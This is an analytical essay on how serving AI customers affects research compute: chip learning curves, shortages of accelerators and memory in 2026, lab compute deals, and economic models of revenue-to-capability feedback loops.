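Here Q is cumulative output, c0 is the unit cost when cumulative output was Q0, and b determines how quickly cost falls. The cost learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output, is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32. At that rate, tripling cumulative output multiplies unit cost by 3^(−0.32), or about 0.70, a fall of about 30%.

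The same formula gives the effect of removing deployment. If serving accounts for two thirds of all the chips ever made, cumulative output without it would be a third as large, and each chip would cost about 42% more. The increase depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Cost learning rate | Increase if serving is half of cumulative output | Increase if serving is two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 18% |
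| 20% | 25% | 42% |
| 28% | 39% | 68% |

It is reasonable to assume that two thirds of accelerators are used for purposes other than research. The five laboratories with the most compute had roughly 40% to 50% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they used half of their share for research, that was only a fifth to a quarter of the world total, although smaller companies also used some of the rest for research.

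### Learning in memory-chip factories

The 20% learning rate comes from *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), a study of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. It used quarterly shipments from 32 companies between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of chip. Much of the learning in this industry consists of raising the yield, the share of chips that work. When a factory starts making a new design, as many as 90% of the chips may be defective, and with experience it can reduce that to under 10%. Raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip by 89%, even if processing a wafer of chips costs as much as before.

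Companies did not disclose what each chip cost to make, so Irwin and Klenow inferred costs from prices and market shares. In their model of competition:

price = cost ÷ (1 − market share ÷ 1.8)

Cost here means the cost of making one more chip, minus the future savings from the experience gained. The elasticity of demand is 1.8, meaning that a 1% rise in price reduces sales by 1.8%. A monopoly charges 2.25 times its cost, while each of ten equal competitors charges 1.06 times. The price would therefore fall by 53% as nine rivals entered, even if nobody had learned anything, so a falling price alone is a poor measure of learning.

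With this adjustment, Irwin and Klenow found learning rates that averaged 20% and ranged from 10% to 27%. The average changed little when they allowed costs to fall with time as well as experience, but the rates for some chip generations changed a lot. The rate for the 1M chip fell from 18% to 1%, while the rate for the 4M chip rose from 19% to 32%, so the average is more trustworthy than the rate for any one chip.

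They also found that companies learn from each other, though a company learns about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. Suppose a supplier has made 1 million chips and its rivals have made 3 million, all used for serving. The supplier has as much experience as if it had made about 1.9 million chips on its own. Without the rivals' chips, its costs would be about 23% higher at a 20% learning rate. Serving on one company's chips can thus make another company's chips cheaper for research.

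Experience with one generation of memory rarely helped with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a meaningful benefit in only two of the seven generations, and none in the two most recent. Seven companies entered the market for 64K chips without having made the previous generation, while five left it. If accelerators follow the same pattern, buying millions of chips to serve today's models will do little to lower the cost of the new chips that laboratories use for later models, because each generation would need its own large sales to become cheaper.

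Other studies disagree about this. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) examines EPROMs, a type of memory that keeps its contents without power, and finds that learning between generations was "pervasive". *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds smaller learning effects in DRAM after allowing for companies that make several products. It also finds that learning is fastest early in a chip's life cycle, so later sales for serving would add less learning.

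Goldberg and colleagues use more recent data, from foundries between 2004 and 2019, to estimate a learning rate of around 22%. They also find that foundries apply what they learn from one technology to others. This makes it more likely that producing chips for serving AI models lowers the cost of later chips, but it also means that foundries learn from many products unrelated to AI. If chips for serving made up a tenth of a foundry's relevant experience, removing them would raise its costs by only about 4%.

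### Volume or the passage of time

Output can rise while cost falls without one causing the other. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law with a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. They collected 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each rule to the data up to a given date, then used it to forecast later costs. Wright's law made the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind.

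The two rules perform similarly because output tends to grow at a steady rate. If cost falls at a continuous rate of m a year and cumulative output grows at a continuous rate of g, replacing time with output gives Wright's law, with:

b = m ÷ g

This is true even if output has no effect on cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that cumulative output rises smoothly even when annual output fluctuates, because it is a sum over many years. A bad year for sales therefore provides little evidence about which of the two explanations is right.

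The same problem arises with accelerators. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If cumulative output grew at that pace and performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, b would be 0.44, which corresponds to a learning rate of 26%. That rate seems plausible, but the calculation can't show whether higher volume caused the improvement. It would give the same answer even if chips would have improved just as fast with a tenth as many customers.

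Causation can also run from cost to output. A cheaper or faster chip makes it cheaper to serve a model, so more people use the model and manufacturers sell more chips. A simple comparison of cost and output would therefore overstate how much manufacturers reduce costs by learning from production.

The Second World War offers a better test because armies ordered weapons for military reasons, and production rose and fell sharply. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, gathered data on American war production, including the total fall in cost of more than 500 products. At Ford, monthly production of one model of armoured car dropped steeply after September 1943, but the hours needed to build each car kept falling. Across all the products, experience and the passage of time each explained about half of the fall in costs.

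If that were also true of chips, the b of 0.32 would fall to about 0.16, and removing serving would raise costs by 19% instead of 42%. Lafond and colleagues warn that experience matters much more for some products than for others, and tanks and ships are very different from memory chips. The 19% therefore only illustrates how much the result depends on the share of the cost decline that production experience caused.

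### What accelerator buyers have paid

Epoch AI has two estimates of how quickly AI chips' performance per dollar has improved. The older estimate, which Epoch AI was still using in May 2026 to describe the historical trend, is about 30% a year. The newer estimate is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It covers chips sold from 2023 to 2025, weighted by how much buyers spent on each chip. Performance per dollar doubles in 2.6 years at 30% a year and in 1.7 years at 49%.

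Performance per dollar improved in bursts that did not closely match the growth in sales. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose about sevenfold between the start of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, but performance per dollar grew at only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. In the short run, buyers gained much more from the new design than from greater volume, which did little to make existing chips cheaper.

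Prices within a chip generation show a similar pattern. In Epoch AI's data, cumulative sales of Nvidia's H100 and H200 grew nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. At a 20% learning rate, that growth would have cut the cost of making them by about 40%. Over the same period, the estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, or by about 18% after inflation. Either production costs fell by less than 40%, or Nvidia and its suppliers kept much of the savings.

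### Memory and packaging

An accelerator does its arithmetic on a logic die, a piece of silicon cut from a larger wafer. Manufacturers use a process called advanced packaging to connect the die to adjacent stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data. Memory accounts for most of the cost of these components. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The last column gives the range when allowing for unusually high or low costs for every component.

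| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Range for fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% | 54–73% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% | 9–22% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% | 9–19% |
| Other components | 15% | 10% | 7–12% |

Total spending on AI chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase, partly because newer chips carry more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. HBM's growing share of spending therefore does not show whether its price per gigabyte rose or fell. Tight supply could raise the share further, and Digital Today reports that Epoch AI expected this if memory prices increased in 2026.

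Serving is most likely to create useful manufacturing experience in memory and packaging. Logic dies share their factories with many other products, but manufacturers make HBM largely for accelerators. HBM is also hard to make, because a typical stack has twelve layers of memory and a fault in one can ruin the whole stack. *The AI Memory Stack*, a page by the venture capital firm Wing VC, gives a reported yield of more than 80% for SK Hynix, the leading supplier.

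If every layer in an HBM stack must succeed, an 80% yield requires each one to succeed about 98.2% of the time. Raising that rate to 99% would increase the yield to 89% and cut the cost of a working stack by about 10%. HBM makes up 63% of component costs, so total component costs would fall by about 6%. Even a perfect yield would save only 20% on HBM, much less than early DRAM makers could save by eliminating defects. The 80% figure is second-hand, though, and each new type of HBM may start with a lower yield.

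### When suppliers keep the savings

A fall in production costs helps a laboratory only if it lowers the price of chips or rented computing. Epoch AI's figures imply that buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, while the four designers' components cost $52 billion. Components were roughly 27% of the price, and the rest covers design, research, overheads and profit. The percentage is inexact because the sales figure also includes Chinese chips, and because components bought in one year may go into chips sold in the next.

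Suppose that losing the volume from serving raised component costs by 42%. Chip prices would rise by about 11% if chip designers passed on only the extra cost, or by 42% if they kept the same percentage margin. Epoch AI estimates that servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre, so the cost of computing would rise by about 7% in the first case and 25% in the second. Both figures are slightly high, because a server also contains parts other than accelerators.

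Suppliers are most likely to keep the savings during a shortage. Irwin and Klenow assume in their formula that companies have spare capacity, but advanced packaging and HBM limited chip production in 2025. When a supplier can sell everything it makes, the price depends mainly on what buyers will pay, so a cheaper process brings the supplier more profit. Better yield is a partial exception because the same factory produces more working chips. For example, raising the yield of HBM from 80% to 89% would increase supply by about 11%, which could help lower prices.

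A company that designs its own accelerators can keep more of the savings. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in Epoch AI's data. The comparison favours the TPU because Epoch AI uses the price Nvidia charges its customers but only what Google pays its manufacturing partners. But this difference also affects laboratories, because Google DeepMind is part of the company that pays the lower price, while a laboratory that rents TPUs from Google also pays Google's margin.

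### Profits and suppliers' research

High margins can also help research later if suppliers spend the money on better chips. Five percent of Nvidia's sales for one quarter in mid-2026 would be $4.8 billion, about seven times its research budget for the whole year to January 2008, when graphics customers funded it.

Some of the apparent effect of experience may come from this research. Lafond and colleagues describe a study of a chemical company in which the fall in costs tracked output most closely for products that had their own research projects, which high sales had made worthwhile. If the same happens with chips, serving AI models could contribute a good deal to progress even without factory workers learning from making more of them.

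Much of the research also happens further up the supply chain. In Pillai's *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, chipmakers drive progress by repeatedly adopting better manufacturing equipment. To fund this research, money from AI customers would therefore need to reach equipment makers as well as Nvidia. But equipment makers also sell to factories that make chips for phones and computers, so they would still have a large market without AI.

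Research spending takes years to produce a new chip. Blackwell chips first reached buyers in large numbers in late 2024. If they took the two to three years that Hooker gives for a typical chip, Nvidia began designing them in late 2021 or 2022, before ChatGPT had created much demand for serving. Revenue from the chatbot boom therefore probably paid for little of the early work on Blackwell, but it should have contributed much more to later generations.

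### Chips made only for inference

Serving models does less to support training if it moves to specialised chips. Inference needs fast memory but not some of the features that training uses, such as high-precision arithmetic for updating parameters, so designers can save money by leaving those features out. Sales of the resulting chips then no longer help pay for the design of chips that can train models, and manufacturers get less practice making chips of that kind.

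Suppose serving accounts for two thirds of all accelerators and half of it moves to inference-only chips. The output of general accelerators would fall by a third, and at a 20% learning rate they would cost about 14% more. But if the new chips used the same HBM, memory makers would lose no experience. Only the other 37% of component costs would rise, so the overall increase would be about 5%. How much more accelerators for training would cost therefore depends on how many parts the two kinds of chip share.

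Chips designed for inference made up a small part of the market that Epoch AI measured up to the end of 2025. Epoch left out Amazon's inference chip, Inferentia, and the company's first training chip because it had no price estimates for them. Together, the two made up less than half a per cent of the computing power it tracked. The true share of inference chips was probably somewhat higher, because Epoch did not track Groq, which also makes them.

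General accelerators are becoming better suited to inference as well. Epoch AI reports that global capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing power grew 2.6-fold. Its measure of inference capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Laboratories can use much of this improvement to generate rollouts and synthetic data, which also depend on fast memory. Specialised inference chips could do this work too, so they would weaken the benefit to pre-training and parameter updates more than the benefit to research as a whole.

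## How serving and research compete for the same chips

Savings from volume production take years to reach AI labs. Meanwhile, a chip cannot run experiments while it is serving customers, and a company that rents more chips to serve its customers leaves fewer for other buyers.

Suppose the world has 100,000 accelerators for rent, and serving and research budgets each pay for half of them. If serving budgets grow by 60% and no new chips arrive, total spending and the rental price both rise by 30%. The same research budget now rents about 38,500 chips, 23% fewer. If money from the new customers raises research budgets by 60% too, the price rises by 60% and each side is back to 50,000 chips. While supply is fixed, extra research money can only move chips from other uses to research.

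### Why supply responds slowly

The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so supply is fixed only in the sense that new orders are slow to change it. The chips that arrive in a given year come mostly from existing factories and go into buildings whose planning began much earlier.

Installing the chips is the quickest step. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that new hardware took about three months to start earning money, and it had cut this to weeks by late 2025. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, and chip factories can take longer. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expanding its capacity in 2026, and its customers still wanted more. Much of that money will probably produce no extra chips until later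 years. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that lead times were getting longer and would slow the growth of compute.

People disagree about how much electricity matters. The head of a cloud company told the Wall Street Journal that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for", according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). Anthropic warns in its prospectus that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay power connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. But Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than many people think. Both views could be right, since a developer may find power for a site opening in 2028 and still have none to spare this year.

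### Prices and shortages in 2026

The clearest sign of competition for chips is that hourly rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026. Epoch AI mentions the rise in passing and shows no price data, so it is hard to tell which chips and contracts it covers. The effect on a buyer would also depend on how many of its chips it rents at current prices. A start-up that rents all its chips this way would get 23% less computing for the same money, while a laboratory that rents a fifth of its chips this way, and has the rest under older contracts, would get about 5% less.

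Small research groups may be unable to get chips at any price. According to the podcast SuperDataScience, teams that have not reserved H100s from the big cloud companies can't count on getting them. Because of the shortage, these teams may never get to try some of their ideas.

Memory is scarce too. The blogger Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of one standard type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Accelerators use HBM, which consists of stacked DRAM chips, so demand for accelerators can also raise the price of ordinary memory. Alderson expects the AI computing shortage to worsen through 2026 and 2027, then ease in 2028 as new factories open. This is one blogger's forecast, but it fits how long factories take to build.

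In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI also estimates how soon demand for serving could exceed capacity. It calculates how many tokens the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce with Kimi K2.6, a large model that anyone may download, and adjusts the calculation to match 111 measured runs of a nearly identical model. The number of tokens depends heavily on the length of the request, because the model stores information about every earlier token and has to read it again for each new one.

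Epoch AI puts demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The range comes from supposing that every software developer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Apple or staff at Meta. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, so the time until a shortage is:

years = log(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ log(10 ÷ 3.4)

| Input tokens per request | Capacity, output tokens per second | Time to shortage, low demand | Time to shortage, high demand |
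|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 4.5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | Already short |

Coding agents often send the longer requests, so their users would notice a shortage first. The estimate leaves out other chips that make up about 60% of the world's AI computing power, but it also counts every included chip as serving customers. Reserving half the capacity for research would make each shortage arrive about eight months earlier.

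The growth rates are the weakest part. The tenfold figure counts all the tokens that Google and other providers process, and nobody outside those companies knows how many come from small, cheap models. Better software also keeps reducing the computing needed for an answer of a given quality. Epoch AI therefore expects a shortage to raise the price of using the largest models while everyday users move to smaller ones.

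### Who gives way when chips are short

Anthropic has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to its prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. The company has lowered usage limits at peak hours and encouraged people to use Claude at other times. According to Tech Brew, frequent outages led some business customers to move to rivals.

At least two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Each dollar it spent on serving paying customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue. If additional serving had earned only half as much per dollar, moving $1 billion of computing from research to customers would have brought in $3.4 billion. Anthropic may have had practical reasons not to move more chips, but its choice suggests that it gave up some sales to protect research. It could not fully meet customer demand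 at least partly because research used so much of its computing.

OpenAI also cut back some products. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that the company scrapped its video-generation model and that Sarah Friar has said the company passes up opportunities because it lacks compute. SuperDataScience reports that OpenAI paused sign-ups for one service to free scarce chips. It is unclear whether the chips went to research or to another product.

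Serving took about $6 billion of the roughly $9 billion that OpenAI added to its compute spending in 2025. If OpenAI had held serving at its 2024 level and kept the same total budget, research could have received at most about $6 billion more, which is a rough upper limit on what it lost to serving. But OpenAI could hardly have kept the same budget, because customers' payments covered much of the cost of serving them.

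### The Colossus 1 rental

In the largest known transfer of chips, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that SpaceXAI had built to train its own models. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of power, according to Ojha in *Anthropic’s Compute Speedrun*. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, almost half of SpaceXAI's total at the end of 2025.

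Anthropic used the chips for customers first. Fortune (2026) reported that the company doubled the five-hour usage limits for its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Techopedia, Anthropic's Tom Brown wrote that the company would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus" within days. The new capacity could still have helped some of Anthropic's research if it let the company keep other chips on experiments that it would otherwise have interrupted.

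Epoch AI reports that Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2. At $3 per chip-hour, $15 billion would rent about 570,000 H100-equivalents for a year. Anthropic paid well above that price unless its part of Colossus 2 was nearly as big as Colossus 1, and Epoch AI thinks a large premium is possible. A large premium would be consistent with Anthropic needing chips immediately.

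Anthropic and SpaceXAI signed further agreements up to October. The deals now run into 2029 and will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers everything, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027, so the transfer may be temporary.

By renting out Colossus 1, SpaceXAI gave up research capacity in exchange for money to buy more later. One year's rent, $15 billion, would buy about 350,000 H100-class chips at the late-2025 price of $26,000 each, if chips make up 60% of the cost of new capacity. That could replace roughly the capacity of Colossus 1, though not immediately. SpaceXAI was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. It released Grok 4.5 two months after the rental began, so losing Colossus 1 did not stop its research, although much of that model's training may have happened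 earlier.

### Research at night

Serving and research compete less for chips when most customers are asleep. A company that wants to answer everyone promptly needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so some are idle at other times and can be used for research.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek described its use of this spare capacity in a 2025 account of its serving system, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. During the day, DeepSeek ran its V3 and R1 models on all the available nodes, each a machine with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At night, it served customers on fewer nodes and used the rest for research and training. Over the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, serving used 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average.

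The capacity this frees depends on the gap between the two numbers:

freed chip-hours per day = 24 × (peak chips − average chips)

DeepSeek used 2,224 chips for serving at its peak and 1,814 on average, so the formula gives 9,840 free chip-hours a day, or 18% of what the peak number of chips could supply. If every day were the same, that would add up to 3.6 million chip-hours a year, worth about $7.2 million at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumes. A training run of 10^25 operations would need about three times as many chip-hours on H100s at 25% utilisation.

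Research would get somewhat less than this in practice, because moving a chip between jobs takes time. If 800 chips switched to research each evening and back each morning, and each switch took half an hour, DeepSeek would lose about 8% of the freed time. It might also keep some chips in reserve for a sudden rush of users.

The more customers a laboratory serves, the more it gains from sharing chips between serving and research. Suppose serving uses a third of a laboratory's chips on average, as at Anthropic in early 2026, and demand varies as much as DeepSeek's did. If the laboratory permanently reserved enough chips to serve customers in its busiest hour, research would have 59% of the total. Sharing would raise that to an average of 67%, giving research 13% more compute from the same chips. If serving used half of the chips on average, the gain would be 29%. A company with customers around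 the world probably has steadier demand than DeepSeek, and would gain less.

Anthropic describes its compute as one shared resource, which suggests that it does something similar, but it doesn't publish how many chips it moves or when. According to UA.News, it has developed software that spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This should make moving chips easier, because a job wouldn't have to wait for one particular type.

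Some kinds of research suit these hours much better than others. A lab can generate rollouts and synthetic data in small batches whenever chips are free. A large pre-training run needs thousands of closely connected chips for weeks, so it is poorly suited to machines that must go back to serving customers every morning.

Night-time discounts, which DeepSeek also offered, can help or hurt research. When a customer moves a job from the afternoon to the night, researchers gain a chip in the afternoon and lose one later. Their total chip time stays the same, but the supply is steadier, which makes longer jobs practical. If the discount attracts jobs that nobody would otherwise have run, researchers lose chip time. Where demand exceeds capacity even at night, sharing chips frees none for research unless the laboratory turns customers away.

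### Losing chips now and gaining them later

For a single laboratory, the balance depends on how much serving earns. In the first half of 2026, after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic had about $4.50 left for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers. Subtracting all its other costs except research compute leaves about $2.20. A dollar of computing moved from research to serving could therefore pay for more than two dollars of research later. OpenAI's 2025 sales left nothing after the costs of serving and marketing, so the chips it used for customers could help its later research only by attracting investors or future subscribers.

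The whole field gains only if suppliers respond by making more chips. Otherwise, Anthropic spends its extra money on chips that somebody else would have used. This can still advance the frontier if those chips would have been used to choose advertisements, but probably not if they would have been used to train a rival's best model.

When serving takes half of all chips, research still has more than it would without deployment if deployment has more than doubled the total supply. When serving takes two thirds, deployment must have more than tripled it. Epoch AI estimates that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that pace, deployment must have brought the build-out forward by more than seven months in the first case and more than eleven in the second.

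Over several years, customer demand seems likely to give research more chips than it takes away, given how sharply investment rose after ChatGPT. Over a few months, research probably loses more than it gains, because a surge in customers takes chips immediately and no new factory can open in time. A surge in 2026 could therefore slow research that year and speed it up in 2028.

Slower sales growth would not necessarily free many chips. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Understanding AI asks whether demand is nearing saturation. But Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the same quarter, which suggests it was still short of chips. Zvi attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competition from OpenAI and others. If so, some of the demand moved to other laboratories, which needed chips to meet it.

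Monthly chip-hours for research and serving at each laboratory would show the short-run effect much better than annual spending does. They would show whether research use falls after a popular launch and how long it takes to recover. The Colossus 1 rental would be a good test, because one could compare the research hours that SpaceXAI gave up with any that Anthropic gained. The most useful evidence of the long-run effect would be chip and memory makers' expansion plans from before and after the surge in demand, and the orders that led them to change those plans.

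## Economic models of the loop from revenue to capability

Sarah Friar described a loop in which better models bring in revenue that buys more compute. This loop can run if customer demand brings researchers more chips over several years. Economists study whether such a loop could keep speeding up without outside help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines it with another loop, in which AI systems help researchers improve AI.

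### How economists measure a loop

Each link in a loop has an elasticity. Suppose a 1% rise in a model's capability raises its developer's revenue by 0.5%, an elasticity of 0.5. If the developer's yearly purchases of training compute and data rise in proportion to revenue, that link has an elasticity of 1. Suppose also that a 1% rise in both compute and data raises capability by 0.6%. The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities, 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.3.

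A loop can sustain acceleration by itself if its strength is above one. For example, when algorithmic efficiency doubles, a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Suppose efficiency stands at 100 and researchers add 10 a year, a growth rate of 10%. At 200, they must add more than 20 a year for the growth rate to rise, so the yearly improvement must more than double when efficiency doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration if it happens without growth in outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers. With a weaker response, growth gradually slows unless outside inputs keep growing.

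### Three terms in one condition

To combine several loops, Cunningham and colleagues use a test from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They apply it to five things that build up over time: algorithmic efficiency, training compute, data, compute for experiments and compute for research inference. A table of five rows and five columns records how strongly the growth of each one responds to the level of each. Acceleration sustains itself if a number calculated from the table, its dominant eigenvalue, is above one. In this case the test reduces to a sum:

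(a × b) ÷ (1 − s) + r × t + (r × b × e) ÷ (1 − s) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity. The values below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Letter | What responds | What it responds to | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | New algorithmic improvements | Capability | 1.0 |
| b | Capability | Algorithmic efficiency | 0.5 |
| s | New algorithmic improvements | Efficiency already reached | 0 |
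| r | Revenue | Capability | 0.5 |
| t | Capability | Training compute and data together | 0.6 |
| e | New algorithmic improvements | Compute for experiments and research inference together | 0.5 |

In the core loop, AI improves its own algorithms. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which helps researchers find further improvements. The loop's strength is (a × b) ÷ (1 − s), where s measures how much past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. If they make new ones harder to find, s is negative and the loop is weaker.

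Revenue enters through the product r × t, which Cunningham and colleagues call the indirect economic loop. The developer uses extra revenue to train a larger model on more data, and the better model earns more revenue. This loop could run even if nobody discovered a better algorithm.

In the direct economic loop, (r × b × e) ÷ (1 − s), revenue pays for experiments and for running models as research assistants, which leads to better algorithms. Despite their names, both economic loops are part of deployment's indirect contribution when the revenue comes from customers.

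With the invented values, the core loop is 0.5, the indirect loop is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the direct loop is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The total is 0.925, slightly below the threshold. If revenue responded twice as strongly to capability, both economic loops would double and the total would be 1.35. The total reaches the threshold when the revenue response is about 0.59, not far above the 0.5 in the table.

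Loops can matter a great deal without reaching the threshold. If the number of human researchers grows steadily, the same equations give a long-run rate of progress proportional to:

1 ÷ (1 − total)

The core loop alone would double the rate, since 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Adding the economic loops would raise the multiplier to about 13, but a multiplier this large is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If the revenue response were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the total would be 0.84 and the multiplier about 6. Progress would also take a long time to reach these rates, and the elasticities would probably change in the meantime.

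The core loop and the economic loops may depend on different abilities. Finding better algorithms takes narrow skills, such as writing fast code and running experiments, while revenue depends on what customers need. If models improved only at the narrow skills, the core loop could accelerate while the economic loops barely sped up. But revenue could also keep the core loop going by paying for the chips researchers need to test their ideas.

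### A calibration without revenue

Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the core loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. They assume that 1% more research effort eventually produces 1% more efficiency, because both have roughly tripled every year. To complete the loop, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, so one point must raise it by at least about 15%.

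For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

Even the 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains. Faster engineers also raise research output by a smaller percentage, since labour is only one part of research. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. In a note about the paper, two of its authors at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the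 link from capability to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain.

The calibration omits the economic loops for simplicity and because Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger ones to be slower. But they describe the effects within one company, where a better model increases revenue and lets the company buy more chips or data, as "self-evidently already occurring".

Laboratories order compute a year or more ahead, so a forecast for the next few months can reasonably omit revenue. But the loop's slowness does not justify omitting revenue from an estimate of what deployment contributes over several years, because a slow loop still counts towards the threshold.

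By rough arithmetic, the economic loops could be large. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If revenue also triples that year, about OpenAI's pace from 2023 to 2025, and better models cause all of that growth, then revenue rises about 0.4% for each 1% increase in effective compute. That makes the indirect loop about 0.4 before counting data. If compute is half of research spending, the direct loop adds 0.2. The 9% estimate implies a core loop of just under 0.6, so the total would be about 1.2.

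That total is too uncertain to show that AI progress is accelerating by itself. It depends partly on how much revenue growth comes from better models, which nobody has measured well. Revenue also grows because people hear about a product or because a company hires salespeople. If better models caused only half of the growth, the total would fall to about 0.9, which is below the threshold.

Research inference may also contribute less than this arithmetic assumes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People could still find improvements for about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. Laboratories evidently expect more from their own agents, as OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research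 compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

A more capable model can attract investment as well as revenue. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that r could instead measure how a laboratory's whole budget responds to capability, because investors supply most of what laboratories spend. This measure fits OpenAI's 2025 accounts better, but it no longer isolates the effect of deployment, since a laboratory can also raise money without customers.

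### Automation across the economy

Davidson and colleagues model the whole economy as a network of research sectors. For example, better software can speed up hardware research, and vice versa. Progress in each sector normally becomes harder as people use up the easier ideas, so growth depends on increasing research effort. Automation can offset this by producing discoveries that help other sectors and by raising output, which pays for more research.

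If these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising. Davidson and colleagues use trends in AI progress to simulate an economy with full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in other sectors. The simulated economy reaches a singularity, where quantities in the equations become infinite, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough.

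The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so its result has little bearing on the next few years of chatbot sales. It doesn't show how much revenue from customers would help laboratories reach that point. It also tracks the output of an entire economy, which may respond to AI much less than one laboratory's revenue does. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

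Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an earlier essay based on work by two of the same economists, suggests that the slower loops may be the stronger ones. It puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for AI improving software, 65% for AI improving chip technology and 80% for AI increasing chip production. These odds are judgements, and they apply only once AI research is automated. But their order makes sense, because a second factory can double output with the same design, while software researchers need a new idea for each improvement. If Forethought is right, a calibration of the software loop alone leaves out the loops most likely to sustain acceleration.

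### How GATE divides compute

The condition in Cunningham and colleagues' paper has no term for the chips that serve customers. Revenue rises with capability as if serving cost no compute. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could automate the world economy, does include this cost. Each year, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment in AI hardware, chip research, software research and other equipment. The planner also divides the available compute:

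compute for training + compute for running models ≤ total compute

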